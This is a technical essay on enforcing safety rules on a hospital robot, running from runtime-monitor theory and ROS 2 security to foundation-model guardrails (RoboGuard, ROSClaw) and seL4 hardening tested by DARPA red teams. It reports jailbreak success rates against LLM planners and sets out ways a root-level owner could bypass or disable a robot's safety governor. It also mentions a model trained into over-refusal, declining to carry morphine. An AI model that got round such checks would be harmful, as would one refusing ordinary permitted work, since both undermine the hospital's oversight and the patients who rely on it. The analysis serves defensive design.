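Faster computers would reduce these delays, but some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor, however fast. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits for a monitor that observes a program step by step and can only halt it. Such a monitor has information only about the steps taken so far in the current run, not about future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

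Let σ be a complete run of the program, which may go on forever, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. A halting monitor can enforce the rule only if it satisfies this condition:

If P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with σ′.

Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. They summarise such rules as "nothing bad ever happens". For example, a robot breaks the rule "never open a drawer without a valid PIN" when it opens a drawer without one, and closing the drawer doesn't undo the violation.

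A monitor that can only halt a robot is suited to enforcing rules that forbid movements, because a robot that never moves obeys all of them. However, such a monitor cannot make the robot carry out a task.

Some privacy rules, such as one that forbids a robot's movements from revealing its cargo, fail the condition in another way. A trip to the cancer ward reveals nothing if the robot also takes linen there, but a great deal if it takes only chemotherapy drugs. Whether a trip breaks the rule depends on other possible runs, so no monitor can tell by examining one run. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the same fixed route for every load, but this also forbids many harmless trips.

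#### Events that nobody can stop

Schneider noticed that even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the event that completes each violation is one it can prevent.

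They compared two rules. The first forbids a login for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule because it can block the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing. A hospital could use such a rule to keep a drawer locked for three minutes after a wrong PIN. The second rule requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because the violation occurs when time runs out without a delivery, and by then it is too late to prevent it by blocking an action.

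The speed rule "never move fast near a person" can't be enforced as written, because someone can step out of a doorway in front of the robot. A monitor can instead enforce a rule about commands, such as "never command the wheels to exceed half a metre per second while the scanner reports something in the slowdown zone".

Even then, the zone must be large enough for the robot to brake. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so one braking at 1 m/s² from 1 m/s needs half a metre. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) proposes a monitor for such cases that predicts possible movements and intervenes before a violation.

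#### Monitors that edit

Most robot monitors can do more than halt the robot. The collision monitor, for example, can replace a command to move at one metre per second with one for half that speed. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They required such a monitor to make every run obey the rule and to leave runs that already obeyed it unchanged.

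An editing monitor can enforce rules that a run breaks temporarily and then satisfies. Suppose the hospital requires a log entry for every drawer opening, but the robot's software sends the command to open the drawer before it writes the entry, so the run breaks the rule between the two steps. A halting monitor must either stop a run that would have complied or let the drawer open with no guarantee that the entry will follow. An editing monitor can hold back the command until the software has written the entry, then release both.

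Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for every rule that satisfies the following condition for endless runs, provided that a computer can check whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing is allowed:

P(σ) is true exactly when infinitely many finite opening parts of σ obey the rule.

These are called *renewal properties*. A run that satisfies one keeps returning to a state in which everything so far complies, and each time it does, the monitor can release whatever it has held back.

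Some reasonable rules fall outside this class. "Every drawer that opens must eventually close" is one, if the robot has several drawers. Staff might open drawer 2 before closing drawer 1, then drawer 3 before closing drawer 2, and so on all day. Every drawer eventually closes, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the commands. The hospital could instead allow only one open drawer at a time, which is less convenient but which a halting monitor can enforce.

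Holding actions back also works less well on robots than on databases. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply before it continues. Most physical actions pose the same problem, because if the monitor holds back a movement, the next sensor reading will show that the robot has not moved.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions into four types according to what a monitor can do with them. The examples here apply its scheme to the hospital robot:

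| Type of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | A speed command to the wheels |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Opening a drawer with a code that only the pharmacy's software holds |
| Insertable | No | Yes | An alarm that people can also set off with a button wired directly to it |
| Observable | No | No | A patient's fall |

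### A duty to help someone who has fallen

Suppose the robot comes across a patient lying on the floor. Neither of its two existing rules requires it to act, so it could obey both and drive carefully around the patient. The hospital might therefore want a third rule requiring the robot to call for help.

A halting monitor can enforce only a weak version of a requirement to call for help. The monitor could forbid a robot that has detected a fallen person from doing anything except calling for help, and halt it if it tries to continue its delivery. But a robot that stands silently beside the person also obeys this rule. Schneider gives a commercial example with the same flaw. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

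Adding a deadline, such as 30 seconds, doesn't make the rule enforceable by a halting monitor, because the rule then has the same form as the delivery deadline that Basin and colleagues showed to be unenforceable.

The monitor needs to be able to make the call itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies monitors to European data protection law, describes a suitable monitor that has access to a clock and can cause some actions as well as suppress others. On the hospital robot, such a monitor could start a timer when it received a report of a fall and call the nurses' station after 25 seconds if the planner had not done so. The clock is essential because the monitor in Ligatti and colleagues' model acts only when the program attempts an action, so it would do nothing if the planner crashed.

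The monitor would also need a connection to the nurses' station and, if SROS2 is in use, permission to send messages there. The action extension to ROSMonitoring could not serve as this monitor in its current form, because it can reject and cancel goals but cannot start them.

A simple monitor could do little more to help than make a call. To move the robot so that it shields the patient from a passing bed, the monitor would have to become a second planner. It would also be more dangerous if someone corrupted it, because it could generate actions as well as veto them, like the Bristol robots' ethical layer. Every version of the rule also depends on a report that someone has fallen, so the monitor would not act if the fall detector failed or someone fed it old camera images.

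### ROS 2 and the three requirements

How close would ROS 2 come to Anderson's reference monitor if a hospital turned on every protection and added a ROSMonitoring monitor?

It would do worst on tamper-proofing, because the monitor and the oracle are ordinary programs that another program running under the same user account can normally stop. Separate accounts and AppArmor profiles would prevent that. The signatures on the permissions files would reveal an edit by anyone who lacked the signing key, so the hospital should keep that key off the robot. But the master switch for ROS's own protections is an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts, so whoever controls how the robot's programs start can turn those protections off. Xia and colleagues also found that a program may be able to escape its limits without changing that setting.

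The second requirement, that the check always be invoked, is easier to meet. ROSMonitoring alone does not meet it, because it redirects only the programs the developer has listed. A program missing from the list can still send goals directly to the navigation software. SROS2 can prevent this by allowing only the monitor to send these goals, and AppArmor can block the route through the motor connection.

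The hard part is finding every route. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some deep in the system, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. On the hospital robot, speed commands might also come from a joystick, a docking program or the routine that frees the robot when it gets stuck, and each new package could add another source.

Whether the check meets the third requirement, size, depends on what counts as part of it. The rules can be very short. The three in Paltrinieri and Ferrando's experiment take one line each, and existing tools can analyse such rules thoroughly. Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers could verify a speed monitor and a drawer monitor separately.

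But the rules work only if the code around them does, including the code that translates messages into statements such as "navigation is active", the encrypted messaging software, the ROS libraries and the Linux kernel. Nobody has proved all of this code correct, and it is far larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too big to analyse.

A well-configured ROS 2 system would therefore be a real improvement on the unprotected collision monitor. It would stop a buggy planner, a careless supplier's module and many intruders on the hospital's network, but its owner could still switch it off.

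### Root access and the Unitree robots

Anyone with root access can defeat all of these protections. They can stop the monitor, read the private keys, replace the AppArmor profiles and restart the robot with the master switch off. A check can survive this only if it runs somewhere root cannot reach, such as secure hardware.

Remote attackers may be able to get root access more easily than robot owners would hope. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. A compromised robot could then automatically find and take over others nearby, so an attack on one robot in a hospital lobby could spread through the fleet as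 the robots passed each other.

The flaw was in the feature that connects the robots to Wi-Fi, which is unrelated to how they plan or move. An attacker could have disabled a governor on one of these robots without examining its rules, even if those rules were perfect. The governor's security depended on every other program that ran with root access.

Unitree was slow to repair the flaw. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that a fix might take years, according to the security group AHA!'s timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). On 29 September, after the disclosure had drawn wide attention, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). But AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed this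 flaw.

*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported that a researcher had found two more ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, one starting over Bluetooth. Neither flaw had a confirmed firmware fix.

Another weakness is in the firmware, the layer beneath any governor. The U.S. National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that the encryption protecting Unitree's firmware updates relies on key material that outsiders can obtain, so someone could alter an update and the robot would still trust it. The problem appeared to affect every model the company was selling in February 2026. The entry adds that there was no publicly documented way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, but this does not help if the owner is the one who wants to remove the governor.

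## Checks outside the model in robots run by foundation models

Programmers can list in advance most of the commands that a conventional delivery robot will issue, such as driving to a ward or unlocking a drawer. They cannot do this for a robot run by a *foundation model*, a large neural network that is trained on a broad range of text, images and other data and accepts tasks in ordinary language.

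*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a foundation model can direct a robot. As a planner, it turns a request like "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of skills that engineers have already programmed. As a *vision-language-action model*, it turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without producing a plan that anyone could inspect.

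Either kind of robot may do things that its makers never considered. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that people have made model-run robots, including commercial ones, act harmfully just by giving them instructions. The 2015 proposal would have required each module to declare its duties, prohibitions and knowledge, but nobody can write such lists for a network with billions of parameters. Engineers can instead train the model to behave safely, check its output, or do both.

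Kim and colleagues divide the problem into three parts. *Action safety* means staying within physical limits on force, joint angles and distance from obstacles. *Decision safety* means acting appropriately in context. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove fails at this without breaking any physical limit. *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time. The hospital robot's speed rule mainly concerns action safety, and its medicine rule concerns decision safety. A robot that obeyed both rules could still frighten patients by rolling up silently behind them.

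### Training safety into the model

Kim and colleagues argue for external checks, but they first present the opposing view that training can make a model safe without them. On this view, if developers make safety a main goal of training, it becomes part of how the model represents a scene and chooses what to do. Training with human feedback or written principles already makes models noticeably better at following users' intentions and less likely to produce harmful output.

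A safely trained model applies its training to the same information it uses to plan, so it doesn't depend on a separate program to recognise a knife or a child. There is also no separate program to delete, because the governor is, in Slocombe and Dennis's terms, integral.

Kim and colleagues reply that training improves typical behaviour but adds no separate check that can stop a bad command before it reaches the motors. Real-world training data contain few catastrophic failures, and a deployed robot will meet hazards that the data lack. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, add that training gives statistical assurance, not a formal guarantee, because the examples cover a tiny part of an unlimited range of situations. Training can also make a model too cautious to be useful, for example if a hospital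 robot refused to carry morphine because the drug is often abused.

This reply shows that training is not enough, but an external check would catch the same mistakes only if it could recognise the hazard.

#### Retraining or replacing the model

Safety training also has to remain effective after owners modify the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further, and a hospital might do so for an innocent reason, such as adapting it to a new gripper. In language models, further training can erode learned refusals, sometimes unintentionally, even when the training examples are harmless.

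The evidence from robots is less direct. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, point out that some safety methods guarantee safety only for the particular control network being trained, so the guarantee is lost if someone swaps the network. They also tested a release gate, which compares each retrained version with the current one before letting it run. The gate rejected all 12 versions of a simulated robot's networks that they had damaged with random noise, but it also rejected about 22 per cent of the undamaged versions.

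The researchers had made the damage large enough that the gate was almost certain to catch it. More importantly for safety, the gate measured only task performance. It would have passed a retrained hospital robot that delivered medicine faster but no longer withheld it from strangers.

Developers could try to remove harmful knowledge from models so that retraining has less to restore. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may need to make models unlearn harmful concepts picked up from internet data. This seems better suited to specialist knowledge about weapons than to household dangers, because a robot needs to know about knives to work safely in a kitchen.

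An owner may be able to switch models instead of retraining one. ROSClaw, a system that connects language models to ROS 2 robots, lets its user do this in less than two minutes by changing one configuration setting. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the same robot with the same 100 trials of provocative requests, such as "Go as fast as you can". GPT-5.2 proposed at least one forbidden command in 9 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 14 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 43 per cent. Those models are no longer current, but the comparison shows that changing one setting can make a robot much less cautious.

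Running the model on the manufacturer's servers would keep its weights out of the owner's reach. Many robot models are too large to run entirely on the robot anyway, according to Sinha and colleagues. But remote hosting protects the model only as long as the robot has to use it, and it exposes the connection to anyone who can intercept or forge messages.

### The decision gate and the action gate

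Kim and colleagues propose a *modular safety guardrail*, which runs separately from the foundation model and checks all of the model's output before it reaches the motors. One layer monitors the robot's perception, planning and control for signs of risk. A second layer, which has two parts, intervenes.

The *decision gate* checks a plan before the robot carries it out. If the risk is too high, the gate blocks the plan and either requests another or prompts the user to clarify. The *action gate* checks low-level commands while the robot moves, and can slow the robot, change its path or stop it. A robot needs both gates because a plan can be wrong from the start or become dangerous later, such as when a wheel slips or somebody steps in the way.

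The two gates can also work together. In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still with the pan. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer converts the hazard into a minimum distance, so the action gate needs no information about heat or children. The action gate keeps the robot 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3, and the robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

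That division of labour is attractive, but all three examples in the paper are thought experiments, and Kim and colleagues report no trials of the architecture.

The gap is larger in the paper's example of a vision-language-action model, which produces no plan. The decision gate has nothing to examine and, in the paper's words, "is bypassed". The action gate can still prevent collisions and slow the arm when the monitoring layer detects that the model's output is uncertain. But a model can be confidently wrong about who should receive a packet of pills. The design therefore loses most of its decision safety on the robots whose behaviour is hardest to inspect. One compromise is to have a language model break a job into named skills, which a gate can check, and let a learned controller carry out each skill.

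### How much a low-level check can understand

A check near the motors receives speeds, positions and forces. A robot arm handing a knife to a child may move slowly, avoid every obstacle and grip with moderate force, so these readings could be the same as if it were handing over a spoon. To tell the two apart, a check has to recognise the knife and the child and apply some common sense. At present that requires another foundation model, which can also make mistakes. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the guardrails for a general-purpose robot may have to be "safety generalists" too.

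Ramnauth and colleagues describe a choice between broad coverage with weak enforcement and narrow coverage with strong enforcement. Mathematical proofs do not remove this trade-off. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends work by Schneider and by Ligatti and colleagues to software agents run by language models, where the judgement that an action breaks a rule may be mistaken. Its guarantees either take those judgements as fixed or depend on stated statistical assumptions. A proof of this kind could show that a gate blocks every handover labelled "dangerous", but not that the labels are correct.

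#### The speed rule

The hospital robot can enforce most of its speed rule without identifying what is near it, because the collision monitor slows it for any object in the zone.

A foundation model could improve on a fixed slowdown zone by enlarging it from, say, one metre to two when it recognises a patient with a walking frame. It could also shrink the zone to save time when it recognises a row of parked carts, but this is riskier. If the model fails to notice a patient, the robot still slows down at one metre, but if it mistakes a patient for a cart, the robot may pass at full speed. A sensible designer would therefore let the model make the low-level limit stricter but never looser, and accept that the robot will sometimes slow down unnecessarily near carts.

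#### The medicine rule

The signal that unlocks a hospital robot's drawer is the same whether a nurse or a thief is standing in front of it, so the hospital relies on a badge or a PIN to identify the person. If the program that checks the badge or PIN controls the lock directly, the foundation model planning the robot's actions can't open the drawer by misjudging who is there.

A PIN lock on the drawer is no longer enough once the robot has an arm. Suppose a nurse enters a valid PIN, takes out a packet and tells the robot to give it to the patient in bed 4. To follow the rule, the robot must then recognise the right patient, notice if a visitor has sat down on the bed, and avoid leaving the packet on a table within a toddler's reach. The lock can't check any of these things. A second model could watch the handover, but a uniform or a confident manner might mislead it as easily as the robot's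 own model.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) offers a useful way to divide such a job, according to when the robot can first verify each claim. The robot can compare the nurse's request with hospital policy before it moves. It can't verify who is in bed 4 until it has sensor data from the bedside, and it has to check the speed and force of its arm continuously. Hospitals can make some of the difficult claims verifiable earlier, for instance by having the robot deliver only to a locked bedside box, which is less convenient but gives them a rule that a simple check can enforce.

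### RoboGuard

RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran and colleagues built, is a decision gate with a language model inside it. Before the robot starts work, a designer gives this guard model a description of the robot's abilities and some general rules. In the experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in two stages:

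1. *Interpretation.* The guard model receives the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and people. It reasons through each general rule in turn and writes a specific version in temporal logic. If the map of the hospital showed a chemical spill in the east corridor, the guard might write G(¬goto(east_corridor)), or "at no moment go to the east corridor".
2. *Enforcement.* An ordinary program joins the specific rules into one formula, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and converts it into a state machine. It runs the proposed plan through the machine step by step. If the plan obeys φ, the robot carries it out; otherwise the program substitutes a plan that does.

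The guard model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't prompt it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies φ. The proof doesn't establish that φ is a good interpretation of the designer's rules, and they acknowledge that safety depends on that interpretation.

RoboGuard was tested on a planner based on the language model GPT-4o, using 70 requests for harmful behaviour such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each request ran in three simulated settings. With instructions designed to defeat the planner's safety training, the unguarded robot adopted the harmful plan in 92.3 per cent of cases, and the guarded robot in 2.3 per cent. When the attacker could also read the guard's internal state, the guarded robot's rate rose to 5.2 per cent. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35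 harmful requests, all of which had succeeded without it. It blocked none of the ten safe tasks, either in simulation or on the real robot.

These results are impressive, but a 5.2 per cent success rate for attacks is high for a robot that carries morphine. If each attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail every time and others may work repeatedly, but a persistent attacker would look for the ones that work. A hospital would have to limit the number of attempts, as banks do with PINs.

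The failures came from the interpretation stage. Some scenes required the guard model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

Kim and colleagues would want the guard to be independent of the planner, because models trained on the same data may overlook the same hazards. RoboGuard's guard model was GPT-4o, as was the planner. Keeping the user's words away from the guard evidently worked well, but it would not help with a hazard that GPT-4o tends to overlook whether it is planning or guarding.

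RoboGuard also relies on an accurate map. In the real-world trial in which the robot was asked to hit someone, the guard imposed no relevant rule until the robot had found a person and added them to the map. On the hospital robot, a map entry reading only "person" would give the guard no basis for applying the medicine rule, so it might forbid handing medicine to anyone, or it might guess.

#### After the robot starts moving

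A check on plans can't catch a problem that arises once the plan is under way. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated safety layer checked requests beforehand and monitored the robot during each task. It blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised requests, the same share as an imitation of RoboGuard that the researchers built for comparison. The layer also detected 61.3 per cent of violations that occurred during tasks, while the imitation detected none.

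The layer detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close, the kind of event the hospital's speed rule covers. It had four environment settings and reacted to people only in the one for spaces shared with humans, which applied in about a quarter of the trials. The researchers had set the chance of detection for each setting themselves, so the figures reflect their design choices rather than the performance of real sensors. The design also makes the response to people easy to disable by reconfiguration, because a technician who selected the wrong setting for a hospital corridor would switch it off while every program kept running.

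### ROSClaw's command validator

Unlike RoboGuard, ROSClaw does not interpret the scene. The language model can act only by calling a fixed set of tools, for example to publish a speed or send a navigation goal. A validator intercepts each call and checks it against a list of permitted channels and limits on speed and turning rate, which were 1 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second in the main experiments. If a call fails the check, the validator blocks it, records it and returns the reason so that the model can try something else.

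The list is as important as the limits because, without it, a model could avoid the speed limit by sending commands on another topic or changing the robot's settings. The experimenters therefore blocked all changes to settings.

Cardenas and colleagues report that the validator blocked every forbidden command, but this is true almost by definition because they counted a command as forbidden when the validator blocked it. A dangerous command within the limits would not have been counted. They describe the limits as enforced rules, "not formal safety certificates", and leave collision avoidance to other software.

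Telling the model about the limits also helped. When the researchers hid the limits from GPT-5.2 but kept enforcing them, the share of trials with a forbidden command rose from 9 to 12 per cent. In ROSA, a comparable system, it rose from 14 to 22 per cent. Training and instructions can therefore support external checks by reducing the number of bad commands the checks have to catch. Some models kept resubmitting commands that the validator had just rejected, and ROSClaw had no automatic way to end the loop.

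On the hospital robot, this validator would allow one metre per second right beside a patient. Halving the limit everywhere would fix the problem but double the driving time. ROSClaw has an optional laser guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 metres of an obstacle, but a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop from full speed. If the model sends a navigation goal instead of a speed, Nav2 chooses the speeds, and they don't pass through the validator.

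To enforce the medicine rule, the hospital could leave the drawer controls off the list. The model could then drive the cabinet to the ward but not open it, and a nurse would open the drawer with a PIN. This is crude, but probably safer than asking a second model whether the person at the drawer looks like a nurse.

The language models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to produce each step. A robot at full speed covers up to 2.3 metres in that time, so a gate that waits for a model's output cannot react in time to a person who steps out of a doorway. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate take precautions, such as slowing the robot, until the decision gate has finished.

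### A safety layer that stopped the robot

A simple check can also fail badly, as Qin and colleagues candidly report in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their layer examined every command to a simulated robot arm. It limited the arm's speed, kept it inside its workspace and out of a forbidden zone, and applied what the configuration file called a force limit. At first they scored the layer by the number of violations it prevented, and it did almost perfectly.

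They then attacked it with bursts of unsafe commands, running each of six tasks 50 times with the layer on and 50 times with it off. On the five tasks with one arm, the layer removed between 98.2 and 100 per cent of violations. But the robot completed none of the six tasks in any run with the layer on.

The success rate of 0.0 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of the six tasks were already at 0.0 per cent with the layer off. Four of those five used untrained controllers with little chance of succeeding. On the sixth task, in which two arms fit a peg into a hole, success fell from 2.0 per cent to zero, a difference of one run in 50. The robot's commands are better evidence. Depending on the task, the layer discarded between 75 and 100 per cent of them and sent zeros instead, so it prevented violations mostly by keeping the robot still.

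The cause was a mistake in the settings. Somebody had placed the forbidden zone, a 10-centimetre square, in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. The program then added an 8-centimetre safety margin on every side, which widened the square to 26 centimetres.

The original test had a second error. The layer never received the arm's position and used a default of zero, which was inside the forbidden zone, so it blocked everything. If the zone had been somewhere else, the same error would have prevented the layer from ever detecting the arm there. The supposed force limit measured the size of the commanded movement and did not use a force sensor.

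On the two-armed task, the layer reduced violations by only 34.9 per cent, from 6,099 to 3,973. Every command passed through the layer, which satisfies Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked, but the layer monitored only the first arm's position, so the second arm could leave the permitted area undetected.

A hospital could guard against such mistakes by testing a new check on a few ordinary deliveries it should allow, as well as on violations it should stop.

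### Protected from the planner or from the owner?

Kim and colleagues call their guardrail "non-bypassable", meaning only that it must examine every proposal from "upstream autonomy components" (the robot's own perception, planning and control software). The paper does not discuss an owner who wants to remove the guardrail. It also requires that engineers be able to update the guardrail independently, so someone must have the power to change it.

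*Harnessing Embodied Agents* offers a proof that no request can bypass its safety layer. The proof assumes that the robot has "exactly one execution channel" and that this channel runs through the layer. The conclusion follows easily from that assumption, but the assumption is hard to satisfy on a real robot, as the search for every route to the wheels in ROS 2 showed. An owner can also make it false by connecting a cable that bypasses the layer. The researchers checked their logs and found no request that had skipped the layer, but the layer's own log would not normally include a command sent by another route.

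The best-informed attacker in the RoboGuard paper could read the guard's internal state but could act only through the wording of instructions to the planner. An owner could also edit the guard's three rules.

| Defence | What keeps the planner from getting round it | What a person with root access could do |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | The guard model receives the map and the rules but not the user's instructions | Rewrite the rules, or delete people from the map |
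| ROSClaw | The model can act only through tools that the validator intercepts | Raise the speed limit, lengthen the list of permitted channels, or command the wheels from another program |
| The layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | The simulated robot accepts commands only from the layer | Choose a more permissive setting, or make the robot accept other commands |

In all three, "non-bypassable" can only mean protected from the planner. This protection is still useful, because in most hospitals a planner that anyone can influence by talking to it is a more likely source of trouble than a disgruntled technician. The layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also stops the robot by default if the layer crashes, so an attacker can't get free movement just by crashing it, though an owner with root access can change that default too.

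Protecting the check from the owner would require safeguards below the software, such as isolating the check in hardware. Sinha and colleagues list this among the open questions for general-purpose robots. They suggest sensors that authenticate their data, which would make it harder to feed false camera images to a guard model, and mechanisms that detect physical or digital tampering before it affects the models. Neither would help if the guard model misclassified a visitor in a genuine image as a nurse.

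## A verified kernel and hardware protection

Anyone with root access can disable the governor on an ordinary robot because it runs on Linux, which lets root stop any program. Engineers can avoid this by running all of Linux as one program on top of a much smaller kernel. The governor can then run outside Linux, where root has no control.

The best-tested kernel for this job is seL4, a *microkernel*. It handles only memory, scheduling, messages between programs and a few similar tasks, and leaves file systems, networking and most drivers to ordinary programs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by its developers, gives its size as about 10,000 lines of C. That is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that people can analyse it completely.

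### What seL4's proofs establish

seL4 controls access with *capabilities*. A capability is a reference to something, such as a stretch of memory or a message channel, combined with a list of what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program can't forge one. On the hospital robot, a designer could create three compartments and allow commands to flow in only one direction:

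planner (with Linux and ROS) → governor → motor driver

The planner's compartment would hold a capability to send messages to the governor, and the governor's compartment would hold one to send messages to the motor driver. Only the driver would have access to the motor connection. A planner with root access inside Linux would still have no capability for the motor connection.

The arrangement depends on the kernel having no mistakes that would let a program escape its compartment. The developers therefore proved a series of theorems about seL4 with Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof:

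- *Functional correctness.* Everything the C code can do is something the kernel's formal specification allows. The seL4 project points out that this rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows.
- *Authority confinement.* No compartment ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it. If A(t) is a compartment's authority at time t and P is what the policy allows it, then A(t) ⊆ P at every later time.
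- *Integrity.* Whatever a compartment does, it can't change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change.
- *Confidentiality.* A compartment can't learn about another without permission, except through differences in timing, which the proof leaves out.

Authority confinement and integrity come close to meeting Anderson's other two requirements, at least against attacks by software. The planner can't alter the governor or acquire a second route to the motors.

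A compromised program can still send the governor any message. A malformed message might exploit a bug in the governor's code and take control of it, including its capability to command the motors. DARPA's *HACMS* attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. The code of a governor running on seL4 must therefore be written very carefully, and preferably formally verified too.

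### What the proofs assume

*seL4*, the paper that reported the first proof, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The developers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. The other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code, which people have reviewed by hand. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it, which is no longer true once a thief opens the robot and alters its parts.

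Another assumption concerns devices that write to memory without going through the processor, as many cameras, network cards and disk controllers do. A planner that controlled such a device might use it to overwrite the governor. The designer has to verify the device's driver or use a hardware unit that limits which memory the device can reach.

The proofs also hold only for particular processors and settings. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give anyone a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel does not automatically keep its programs apart. Suppose an engineer gives the hospital robot's Linux compartment a capability for the motor connection for debugging and forgets to remove it. The kernel would then allow the bypass, as its specification requires.

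Such a slip is easy to make because a system of this kind contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The developers wrote a tool, CAmkES, that generates the settings from a diagram of the compartments and produces a proof that the two match. They also proved that a precise model of the program that applies the settings at start-up is correct, but they have not yet proved this for the program's code.

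*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so at the same rate a proof would take tens of thousands of person-years. It therefore makes sense to verify a small kernel and put it underneath Linux instead.

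### The helicopter test

DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher's *DARPA's HACMS Program* explains that researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that only those engineers could access. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that the aircraft project was to cost $18 million over four and a half years.

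In 2013 a *red team*, a group of professional hackers working for DARPA, broke into the original helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or flown it wherever they chose. The helicopter had a flight computer, which flew it, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. Boeing rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. Engineers moved the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security but made the next stage possible.
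2. They split the software into compartments connected by narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the ground communications, encryption and mission manager as small programs that ran directly on seL4, in a language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux because rewriting it wasn't worth the effort.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system, compartment by compartment.

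The red team then had six weeks to break in and failed. DARPA then let the team start inside the camera's compartment, with all the code and documentation and root access to its Linux system, but the team could not get out. DARPA's account gives no duration for this second attempt.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, with people on board. One attack came from rogue camera software and another from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that on a helicopter without the new protections, such a virus could infect the data logger, spread to the camera software and fold the camera away, ending any mission that relied on the camera for guidance. On the rebuilt helicopter, the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe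 flight, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

This is the best evidence on this subject that a check can survive an attacker with root access. The camera's compartment corresponds to the hospital robot's planner, and the mission manager corresponds to the robot's governor. DARPA later brought the quadcopter to the DEF CON hackers' conference in August 2021, and nobody there defeated it either, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), a leader of the group behind seL4.

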